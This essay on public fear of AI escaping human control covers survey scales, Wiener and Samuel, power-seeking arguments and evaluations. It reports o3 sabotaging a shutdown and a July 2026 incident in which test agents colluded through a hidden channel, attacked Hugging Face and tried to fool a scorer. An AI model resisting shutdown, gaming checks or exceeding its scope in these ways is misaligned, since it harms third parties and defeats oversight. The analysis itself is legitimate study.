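A fear scale adds up a person's answers to several questions, so its meaning depends on what those questions are. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, criticise an earlier scale for "fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence". Its authors, Liang and Lee, had used it to estimate that about a quarter of Americans had a heightened level of this fear. Respondents said how afraid they were of four things:

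- robots that can make their own decisions and take their own actions
- robots replacing people in the workforce
- artificial intelligence
- people trusting artificial intelligence to do work

Only the item about robots that make their own decisions describes a machine acting by itself. The item about robots replacing people at work could apply to perfectly obedient robots, and the item about trust concerns what people do. A cashier who fears only for her job could therefore get the same score as someone who fears only that robots will escape control.

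Kieslich and colleagues designed a scale that distinguishes whether an AI system recognises something, predicts something, recommends an action or makes the decision itself. They asked 891 people in Germany about systems for loans, job applications and medical treatment. In medicine, respondents saw little threat in a system that recognised an illness or recommended a therapy, but more in one that decided on the treatment alone. They were more worried about the systems for loans and job applications than about the medical ones.

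These answers show concern about handing decisions to machines. A system that refuses someone a loan may be doing just what the bank wants, in which case only the applicant has lost control.

Kieslich and colleagues also distinguish threat from fear. In the psychological theories they draw on, people become afraid when they judge that a danger is serious and see no good way to cope with it. A tiger in a zoo frightens visitors much less than the same tiger would in the wild, although they know how dangerous tigers are. If this is right, people who believe they can correct or stop a machine could consider it highly dangerous without being afraid of it.

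Scales of "AI anxiety" are broader still. One of the best known, published by the Taiwanese researchers Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang in 2019, has 21 items: eight about learning to use AI, six about losing jobs to it, three about human-like AI, and only four about its misuse, malfunction or independence. A high score may therefore reflect little more than dread of learning to use AI.

The name of the last group of items, "sociotechnical blindness", is also a problem. The term means overlooking the people who design and run AI systems, so anyone who worries that AI may get out of control is scored as overlooking them. That may be true of some people, but the scale can't show it, because it measures anxiety, not knowledge of who runs AI systems.

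### What surveys ask about control

Opinion surveys reach many more people but often use still vaguer questions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. This shows that worry has become more common, but people could be worried about anything from cheating in schools to human extinction.

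In another Pew survey, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 55% of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The likely obstacles are the employers, companies and public agencies that decide where to use AI, not machines that disobey them.

Pauketat and colleagues cite a series of nationally representative American surveys on harm from AI. In 2021, 51% of adults thought AI might harm them personally and 69% thought it might harm people in the United States. In 2023, 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Even the answers about extinction don't show what people were afraid of, since some may have imagined a machine that nobody could stop and others a government using AI to build weapons.

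To measure the fear of losing control, a survey would have to describe the loss, for example by asking how likely people think it is that an AI system will do serious harm while its developers try and fail to switch it off. All the answers above were also given before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so they don't show how people reacted to a real case of this kind.

### Who wants to be in control

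Winner suggested that losing control troubles people only if they thought they ought to be in control, but he offered little evidence from outside the West. Ge and colleagues (2024) provide some in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, which distinguishes two cultural models of the self. In the independent model, which they associate with European Americans, people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings. In the interdependent model, more common in China, people see themselves as closely connected to others and to their surroundings, which also act on them.

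In two surveys, European American, African American and Chinese respondents described their ideal AI. Chinese respondents placed less importance on controlling AI than European Americans did, and more on feeling connected with it. They were also more likely to prefer AI that could influence people. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups.

This supports Winner's suggestion up to a point. But a preference about an ideal AI differs from a fear of a real one, and someone who trusts the government to supervise AI may feel less need to control it personally. The paper calls its evidence preliminary. Comparing people within China who have different levels of trust in the government would help show whether ideas about the self are the cause.

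Worries about identity also occur outside the West. Ferrari describes a study of the comments that 900 Japanese people made after seeing videos of human-like robots in everyday situations. Many were afraid that the robots would threaten human relations and identity. Many also feared that people would use the robots for evil, which is a fear of the users.

### People who use AI every day

Most of this evidence comes from people who had only read about or watched a machine and had not interacted with it. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) note in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality, 3D and 2D* that even research on humanoid robots often relies on depictions instead of real encounters. The participants in the Corion experiments came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and may differ from the general public. They also answered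 only once, minutes after reading the description, so the effect may have disappeared by the next day.

A person can agree that AI may be harmful and still use a chatbot as before, and some people describe doing this in interviews. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, they collected diaries, visited participants at home and at work, and interviewed them.

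People most often said that AI had made them more capable. Koh, in Singapore, used it to learn about autism services for his son so that he could judge whether the clinicians knew their job. He no longer felt that things were "out of control". Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly replied that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to make the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways.

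Many of the same people were worried. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Others were afraid of becoming dependent on AI. Elsa, a German actor and writer, felt powerless over what AI would do to society and said, "I can't stop it". Most participants doubted that AI would be good for society, but they did not plan to use it less.

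This can be consistent. Koh can have more control over his son's care while having no say in how companies develop AI. If he gave up his chatbot, he would lose that added control and still have no say. Samuel Butler described machines gaining power this way, through people who each have a good reason to keep them.

The study is biased because Beacock and colleagues chose daily users, who had presumably found AI worth using. Several of the researchers also work for Google, which makes a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that feeling more capable isn't the same as being more capable. To check whether users' abilities had improved, someone would have to test what people like Travis can do without AI, then test them again after a year of heavy use.

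For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Language models sorted the posts into themes, and another program estimated the emotions in them. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risks. Since people join these communities because they are already distressed or alarmed, the posts cannot show how common such fears are.

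The largest group of posts that Zhu and colleagues classified, nearly 39%, was about difficulties with self-control. These posts described compulsive use, relapses and attempts to recover. A user who can't stop talking to a chatbot has lost control of a habit rather than of the machine, since the chatbot stops as soon as the user closes it.

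## Machine goals in the arguments about AI escaping control

People who argue that AI may escape control have in mind a machine that keeps working towards something after people have tried to stop it, not a chatbot that its user can close. Most of them assume only that the machine would have a goal in the agent sense and that people could get in the way, not that it would be conscious or resent its makers.

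### Turing's pupil and Wiener's bottles

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) proposed educating a machine much as a teacher educates a child. The teacher would have one key for pleasure and another for pain. In time the machine would treat other things as desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure. Turing expected such machines to overtake people quickly, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

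Turing didn't explain how cleverer machines would come to be in charge. Butler thought people give machines power because machines are useful, and Turing may have meant only that. But Turing's two keys also give a machine a way to acquire aims its teacher did not choose, which is missing from Butler's account. A teacher who presses the pleasure key whenever an answer sounds confident may end up with a machine that aims to sound confident.

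Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought this belief led people to assume that a machine always stays open to correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing, calculated which weights would have best separated its wins from its losses, and continued with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

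As with the chess computer, losing to the machine did not mean losing control of it, but Wiener also had a stronger argument, about time. To control a machine, people have to see what it is doing, judge whether that is bad and then act, and a fast machine may finish before they do. He compared people in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he gets no signals about his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt even with a working off switch, because he finds out six months too late that nobody wants the bottles.

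Like the factory, the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which Wiener retells, does exactly what its owner asked. A man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the company whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted. If people can't intervene once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire".

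Wiener also used the older comparison of machines to slaves. He argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that the two don't go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. This argument differs from the bottle factory example because the slave had wishes of his own. The modern case for worrying about AI comes mainly from the bottle factory argument, which doesn't require the machine to have any wishes.

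### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in Science four months later. In the passage collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that the intentions it seems to show are those of the programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

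This is a good answer to the fear that a checkers program might come to hate its opponent, but not to the bottle factory example, where the damage comes from the owner's own purpose. In 1952 Wiener himself had said that machines were dangerous because they embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings" (quoted in Samuel, 1981, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*), not because of "an independent will". The two men agreed that machines have no will but disagreed about how reassuring that is.

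Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. His view was reasonable for the computers of the intervening two decades, which had done a great deal of good. But none of them combined a broad goal with the ability to act faster than people could follow, so we can learn little from their record about machines that do.

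Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded by speaking of subsidiary intentions. A program written to win will try to capture pieces even if the programmer never thought about captures, because the goal and the situation determine which subsidiary intentions follow. Samuel could at least say that his program derived them by rules he had written. The developers of a large language model write the procedure that adjusts the model during training, but nobody writes the rules by which the trained model picks its next step.

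### Subsidiary goals that suit almost any goal

In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any capable machine would have certain subsidiary goals. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* begins with a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because it can't win games while it is off and can win more of them with more computing power. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them, so the word does not imply that the robot feels any urge.

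The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two claims about machine goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to play chess. His instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

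A small calculation shows why staying on might suit many different goals. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach whichever it likes of three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and by symmetry each outcome has the same chance, 1/4, of being the best. The machine does best by shutting down only if the shutdown outcome comes top. The probability that the best outcome requires staying on is therefore

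1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If *n* outcomes are open to a machine that stays on, its goal favours staying on in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, so nine outcomes would make the figure 9/10. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), for idealised agents that always take the best course available. The calculation doesn't assume that the machine fears death. With three outcomes, its goal favours shutting down in a quarter of cases, and in those cases it would shut down.

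### What follows for real machines

The 3/4 probability depends heavily on the assumptions. If the three outcomes of staying on are always equally good, the machine is comparing only two values, and the probability falls to 1/2. It also falls if developers succeed in making the machine value shutdown. For example, if training has put the value of shutting down somewhere between 0.9 and 1, while the other three values still range evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that staying on is best is only about 14%.

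The number of outcomes in the example also depends on how we divide them. After a shutdown, the owner might repair the machine, sell it or switch it on again next week. If we count those as three outcomes, the probability is again 1/2.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the general claim. He imagined a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires and asked whether its choices would be biased in any direction. He found that they would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. But he found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases support the prediction of a catastrophe weakly at best.

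David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), objected to inferring a danger to humanity from the mathematics. Showing that some power is useful for most goals does not show that an agent would seek enough of it to disempower everyone else. Money is useful to nearly every student, whatever her plans, but hardly any students rob banks, because robbery is risky and most plans don't need that much money.

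I think both objections succeed if 3/4, or any similar figure, is read as a forecast. Developers do not pick goals at random, and nobody knows what distribution of goals their training methods draw from. Training could make the risk lower than in the random case, because developers can reward a model for accepting correction, or higher, because they also reward it for finishing long and difficult tasks despite obstacles. The calculation still refutes the idea that a machine with a harmless goal must behave harmlessly.

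### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Many scientists reject this argument because they think it attributes human ambition to machines. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that its proponents confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued that being able to find means to an end is not the same as wanting something, and that people associate the two because human intelligence evolved in competitive animals. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that the wish to dominate comes from a survival instinct shaped by evolution, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it, any more than horns do. They argued that AI has no such instinct because it never had to evolve.

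Pinker's argument is a convincing reply to *R.U.R.* He even agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that intelligence does not fix an agent's goals. They disagree over whether a machine must have domination as a goal before it does anything dangerous.

In a 2019 online debate with LeCun and Zador, Stuart Russell argued that a machine could resist being switched off without hating anyone or having an instinct to survive. His example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 99% of the time, and if it can disable the switch without any downside, it succeeds every time. A robot that maximises its chance of success therefore disables the switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

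The argument depends heavily on the words "at no cost". If tampering with the switch has a 5% chance of breaking the robot, the robot does better to leave it alone, with a 99% chance of delivering the coffee instead of 95%. LeCun also replied that the robot has no further reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards. He is right that a limited goal limits the trouble, but some tasks only look limited. A robot that has to fetch coffee from a building with no coffee in it can never finish, so it always has a reason to stay on.

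Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it gives its plan a 60% chance of being good, worth +1, and a 40% chance of being bad, worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets a person decide, and the person allows good plans and stops bad ones, the average is 0.6. So the machine has a reason to leave the off switch working. The reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, or if it expects the person to often stop good plans by mistake.

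### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on a machine's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than its goals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that control depends on this power and that people decide how much of it a machine gets. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with more and more human work consisting of supervising it.

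Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice early if a machine takes its orders disastrously literally. If it filled a warehouse with paper clips when asked to order office supplies, the company would find out long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard catastrophe from such machines as speculative, though they don't rule it out. They prefer measures that other industries already use, such as narrow permissions, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-outs, which work whatever goals a machine has.

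The argument works only if small failures reveal the same faults as large ones would, and if people are a machine's only source of power. The first condition is doubtful for a machine that behaves differently when someone is testing it. The second fails for an agent that can break into computers, because it can get access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that keeping intruders out is an ordinary engineering problem, and that a company that runs such agents without the usual protections is being careless.

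### Testing whether models have stable goals

All these arguments assume that the machine has a goal that stays the same across situations. Researchers have tried to find out whether language models have such goals, at first mainly by asking them what they prefer.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave models pairs of possible outcomes, asked which they would rather have, and repeated this for many pairs. Then they looked for a single scale of value that would explain the answers. In the kind of scale they used, each outcome *x* has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

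Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, for example, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time. Answers that go round in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, fit no such scale.

The preferences of larger models fitted a utility function better and were less often circular, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Disturbingly, some models valued people's lives differently depending on their country. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

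A model can answer questions about its preferences consistently without having a goal, just as a person can rank holiday destinations consistently without planning to visit any of them. The answers may also depend on how researchers ask. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural preferences of leading models shifted a good deal with small changes in the format of the question. When a model is forced to choose between two options, it has to pick one even if it is indifferent, and a slight habit of picking the first can then look like a value.

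In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. Suppose tests show that a model can measure single blocks and plan well enough to build a tower ten blocks high. If it builds only seven, it lacked persistence rather than skill. Most of the models fell short in this way. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt reduced it only a little. The tests did not measure whether a model has goals of its own.

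Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested in 2025 whether AI models would allow a shutdown. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

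This looks like Russell's robot, but the model had conflicting orders, because it was also told to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that gave the shutdown priority, and the resistance disappeared. This suggests that the resistance came from a badly specified order more than from a wish to survive. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the model's compliance depended on such careful wording.

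A study from January 2026 asked whether models fail by aiming at the wrong thing or by aiming at nothing in particular. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Alexander Hägele and colleagues ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes. Incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

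If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 14, its incoherence is 0, as expected of a system that aims steadily at the wrong target. If it outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half, its incoherence is 1. If it alternates between 12 and 16, its bias is 4 and its variance is 4, so its incoherence is 4/(4² + 4), or 0.2.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, and that in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are probably the best evidence so far against picturing a language model as a single-minded maximiser. But the results are averages over many errors, so a model that is usually incoherent could still sometimes pursue a bad goal for days.

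Evidence from ordinary use points to something in between. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished (METR, 2026). It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

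The incident of July 2026 is the hardest case for all these accounts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had instructions to break into a target program through one specified weakness and in no other way. The test's makers estimated that about 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a channel for exchanging messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company with no part in the test.

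The Decoder reported in July, from OpenAI's account, that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. But after six days at OpenAI's offices, outside researchers concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

They had already found a way to produce the correct answers within hours. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated, so they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. According to METR, just handing in the answers would have earned them full marks.

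Much of the evidence suggests that the agents were pursuing an assigned task beyond its bounds rather than ends of their own. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the most common reason agents wrote down for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer. One of the main coordinators seemed to abandon the attack when it turned up nothing useful for the test, although METR notes that this agent's record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents reported this to the others and waited.

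Yet the assignment doesn't fully explain the agents' behaviour. They had read that other methods were forbidden, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. Some also risked failing their own task to get information that would help only the others. A few of these thought they already faced disqualification and so had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help. METR describes a general inclination among the agents to help their "peers". One researcher suggested that this came from training in which agents learned to collaborate, but METR had no mandate to examine that training.

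The two descriptions are compatible once we separate final from instrumental goals. The attack was an instrumental goal, which the agents adopted to get a passing mark. It was still an end of their own in the agent sense used here, because it guided their behaviour and no person set it or would have endorsed it. The passing mark was itself a proxy for what the agents could do, which OpenAI was trying to measure, just as the number of bottles was a proxy for profit in Wiener's factory.

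Samuel could still call the attack a subsidiary intention, but he could no longer say that it followed rules specified by the programmer. Pinker, LeCun and Zador were right that intelligence does not have to come with a wish to dominate, since the records show no such wish and the attack happened without one. An observer taking Dennett's intentional stance would have been wise to assume that the agents wanted to pass and would try anything that might help. Exclamations in the agents' written reasoning, such as "OH MY GOD!", are no evidence that they were subjects.

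The case also lends some support to instrumental convergence. Agents set to work on an exam went after login details, internet access and other computers, because these were useful. Gallow and Thorstad can fairly point out that this was very far from seeking power over humanity, and that only a small fraction of the agents launched took part. It isn't known how many of the rest never came across the channel or had tasks they could solve honestly. At least one agent came across the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out.

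The incident is awkward for Hägele and colleagues. Hundreds of agents kept to one aim for days and developed conventions for dividing work and vetoing each other's plans. They got far even though they interfered with each other, crashed their own runs in failed experiments, and based the whole project on a mistake about the scorer.

Researchers could test whether the agents' goals went beyond the assignment by giving the same agents only solvable tasks, or by telling them halfway through that the marks no longer counted. If the agents carried on attacking, the assignment would explain very little of the attacks. METR could not run such tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could also redact the report, and the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read most of the records.

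OpenAI's later disclosures make the incident look less isolated. In a conference talk in August, it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's inquiry covered neither. The Decoder reported that METR had already called for companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet been able to do so in this case.

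### What counts as losing control

Governments need a definition of loss of control that doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for policymakers in many countries by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides one. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

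The definition does not mention consciousness, intentions or goals. It would cover Russell's robot if nobody could switch it off, and it might cover the end of a gradual disempowerment, if people could no longer realistically take back what they had handed over. It leaves out a hacked laptop like Jessica's, which somebody else controls. The report, published in February 2026, judged that AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario but were improving at the relevant abilities.

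By this standard, the July incident was a failure of control but not a loss of it. The agents acted for days in ways no one had authorised, and they got round obstacles. But most of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

What counts as "extremely" costly is a matter of judgement, and the cost of regaining control includes working out what the machines did as well as stopping them. Wiener warned that people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished. The main phase of the attack took about a day. Three investigators then spent six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing to reach answers that they still call preliminary.

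## Whether explaining the fear refutes it

Some critics of the worry about AI pay little attention to machines and instead claim to explain why people worry. A critic may say, for example, that a technology executive fears a ruthless machine because he is ruthless himself. If that is true, it can seem that nobody else needs to worry about the machine.

### Arguing from the cause of a belief

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to undermine a belief by exposing what caused people to hold it. Applied to AI, it has three steps:

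1. People believe that AI may escape control because of a certain cause, such as their own ruthlessness.
2. That cause would make them believe it whether or not it were true.
3. So their belief is unjustified.

The usual objection is that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives smoking bans as an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass one, and the tobacco industry later brought this up when other countries considered bans. The history is irrelevant because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful.

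But Boudry thinks that a belief's origins often matter. In a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a glass, which then spells out messages although nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that people move the glass with tiny muscle movements they don't notice. Someone who believes in spirits only because the glass moved no longer has a reason to, since it would have moved without spirits. Boudry concludes that people can ignore where a belief came from only if they have solid independent evidence for it.

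A belief's origins can also count in its favour. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that people trust a chess computer's advice because they know how it searches for moves, even though they can't check the search themselves.

Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief may still be true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, considers people who take their beliefs from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. They have no good reason for their beliefs, but about half of those beliefs will be true. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the source is usually wrong, and such sources are rare.

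Some rough numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI will escape control, and then you learn that an engineer is worried about it. If engineers like her are 80% likely to worry when the danger is real and 40% likely when it isn't, your estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%.

Now a critic convinces you that she would have been 80% likely to worry either way. Her worry is then no longer evidence, so your estimate goes back to 10%. To lower it further, you would need evidence about AI.

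### Technologists who recognise themselves

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known explanation of this kind in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, so Chiang asks why many technologists don't. He answers that they are used to companies that pursue growth single-mindedly and ignore the damage, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

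Chiang concludes that the fears are probably genuine. He considers whether the warnings are a ploy to distract people from what technology companies do with their data, but he doubts it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had good reason to try this, was complacent about AI.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He is reluctant to say that even his own patients are projecting. If a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, then learn later that the husband was abusing them. Such diagnoses are also very easy to invent. As an example, Alexander suggests that perhaps physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities.

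He also disputes the argument's first step, because the worry did not start in Silicon Valley. He traces it to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wiener had already published his version in 1960. Chiang could answer that he was explaining why the warnings had become so prominent, not who thought of them first. Their prominence is worth explaining, but billionaires may take up an idea for bad reasons even when its originators had good ones.

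Alexander compares Chiang's argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has behaved badly. He says the only difference is that we already believe in global warming. But that difference is important if Boudry is right. The evidence about the climate makes the celebrities' motives irrelevant, and in 2018 there was much less evidence about AI escaping control.

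The cause Chiang names may even give the worry some support. Klement describes cases in which a belief results from a fact that makes the belief likely to be true. If technologists got the idea of a runaway machine by watching companies pursue growth at the expense of things their own employees care about, they got it from a real example of something that pursues a goal and is hard to correct. Chiang says that the people who run corporations can presumably step back and ask whether they are doing the right thing, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for it. This weakens his suggestion that a machine clever enough to be dangerous ought to be able to do the same. A company is still very different from a machine, so the example makes the worry easier to understand without showing that it is correct.

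Chiang later argued directly against part of the worry. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he disputed the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. That argument is about machines, so its soundness doesn't depend on the character of technologists.

### People who expect to be dominated

A similar explanation is that people who have dominated others expect something stronger to dominate them. Chiang hints at this when he says that billionaires saw nothing wrong with ruthlessness until someone else might be better at it. In his 2017 essay *Intelligence: A History*, the British philosopher Stephen Cave argued that Western thinkers since Aristotle had used intelligence to justify ruling over slaves, women and colonised peoples, so it is not surprising that people dread very clever machines.

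If this is the main cause, the fear should be strongest among people with the most power. But in Pew Research Center surveys, American women, who on average have less power than men, have tended to be warier of AI. These surveys measure concern about AI in general, though, and women may have other reasons to worry, such as fake sexual images.

The second step is doubtful too, because the history is itself a kind of evidence. Groups with better weapons and organisation often did conquer others, and someone who remembers this is generalising from real cases. The generalisation is weak because all the conquerors were human. Pinker's objection that people wrongly assume intelligence comes with human ambitions is therefore a better reply to this person than a remark about their guilty conscience.

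### Monsters and self-fulfilling stories

Monster theory comes from the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen, who proposed in 1996 that monsters express the anxieties and desires of the cultures that imagine them. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies seven theses of the theory to AI and gives the sixth as "Fear of the Monster Is Really a Fear of the Self". Cohen's own sixth thesis is that fear of the monster is really a kind of desire, so the emphasis on the self is more Tlili's than Cohen's.

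Tlili attributes the fear of AI to several fears about ourselves. People worry that they lack the skills to use it, or feel uncomfortable when a biased program reminds them of their society's prejudices. He suggests that a rogue AI often stands for our own capacity for destruction. A theory with so many possible causes is hard to test, and he does not try to measure any of them.

At least one of these causes also depends on facts about the technology. Language models learn from what people have written, so someone who thinks badly of people has some reason to be wary of a machine that learned from them. Tlili interprets the fear without concluding that it is groundless, and he wants people to regulate AI as well as examine themselves.

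The philosopher Francesca Ferrando argues in *Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?* (2025) that stories in which AI is the enemy help create that enemy, and that the real danger comes from the intentions of the people who make and use AI.

If stories do create the enemy, the debunking argument fails at its second step, because the fear affects whether the danger is real. Depositors who hear a false rumour that their bank is failing may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Something similar could happen with AI if governments that expect hostile machines rush to build their own first.

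The stories may also influence the machines directly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained language models on varying amounts of text about AI that behaves badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose to misbehave more often in tests, while more text about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect. These models were small by current standards. If the result holds for larger ones, it is a reason to tell different stories, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

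Ferrando's claim about intentions resembles Pitt's view that what we really fear is other people. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with Ferrando's claim, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

### Popular images and expert arguments

The best-supported cause of the fear is people's tendency to see intentions in things like moving triangles and unpredictable alarm clocks, though none of these writers rely on it. Boudry uses this tendency to debunk religious belief. In the theory he describes, people evolved to detect too many agents because mistaking the wind for an enemy did their ancestors little harm, while missing a real enemy could be fatal. A critic of the AI worry can argue that people now make the same mistake with fluent software.

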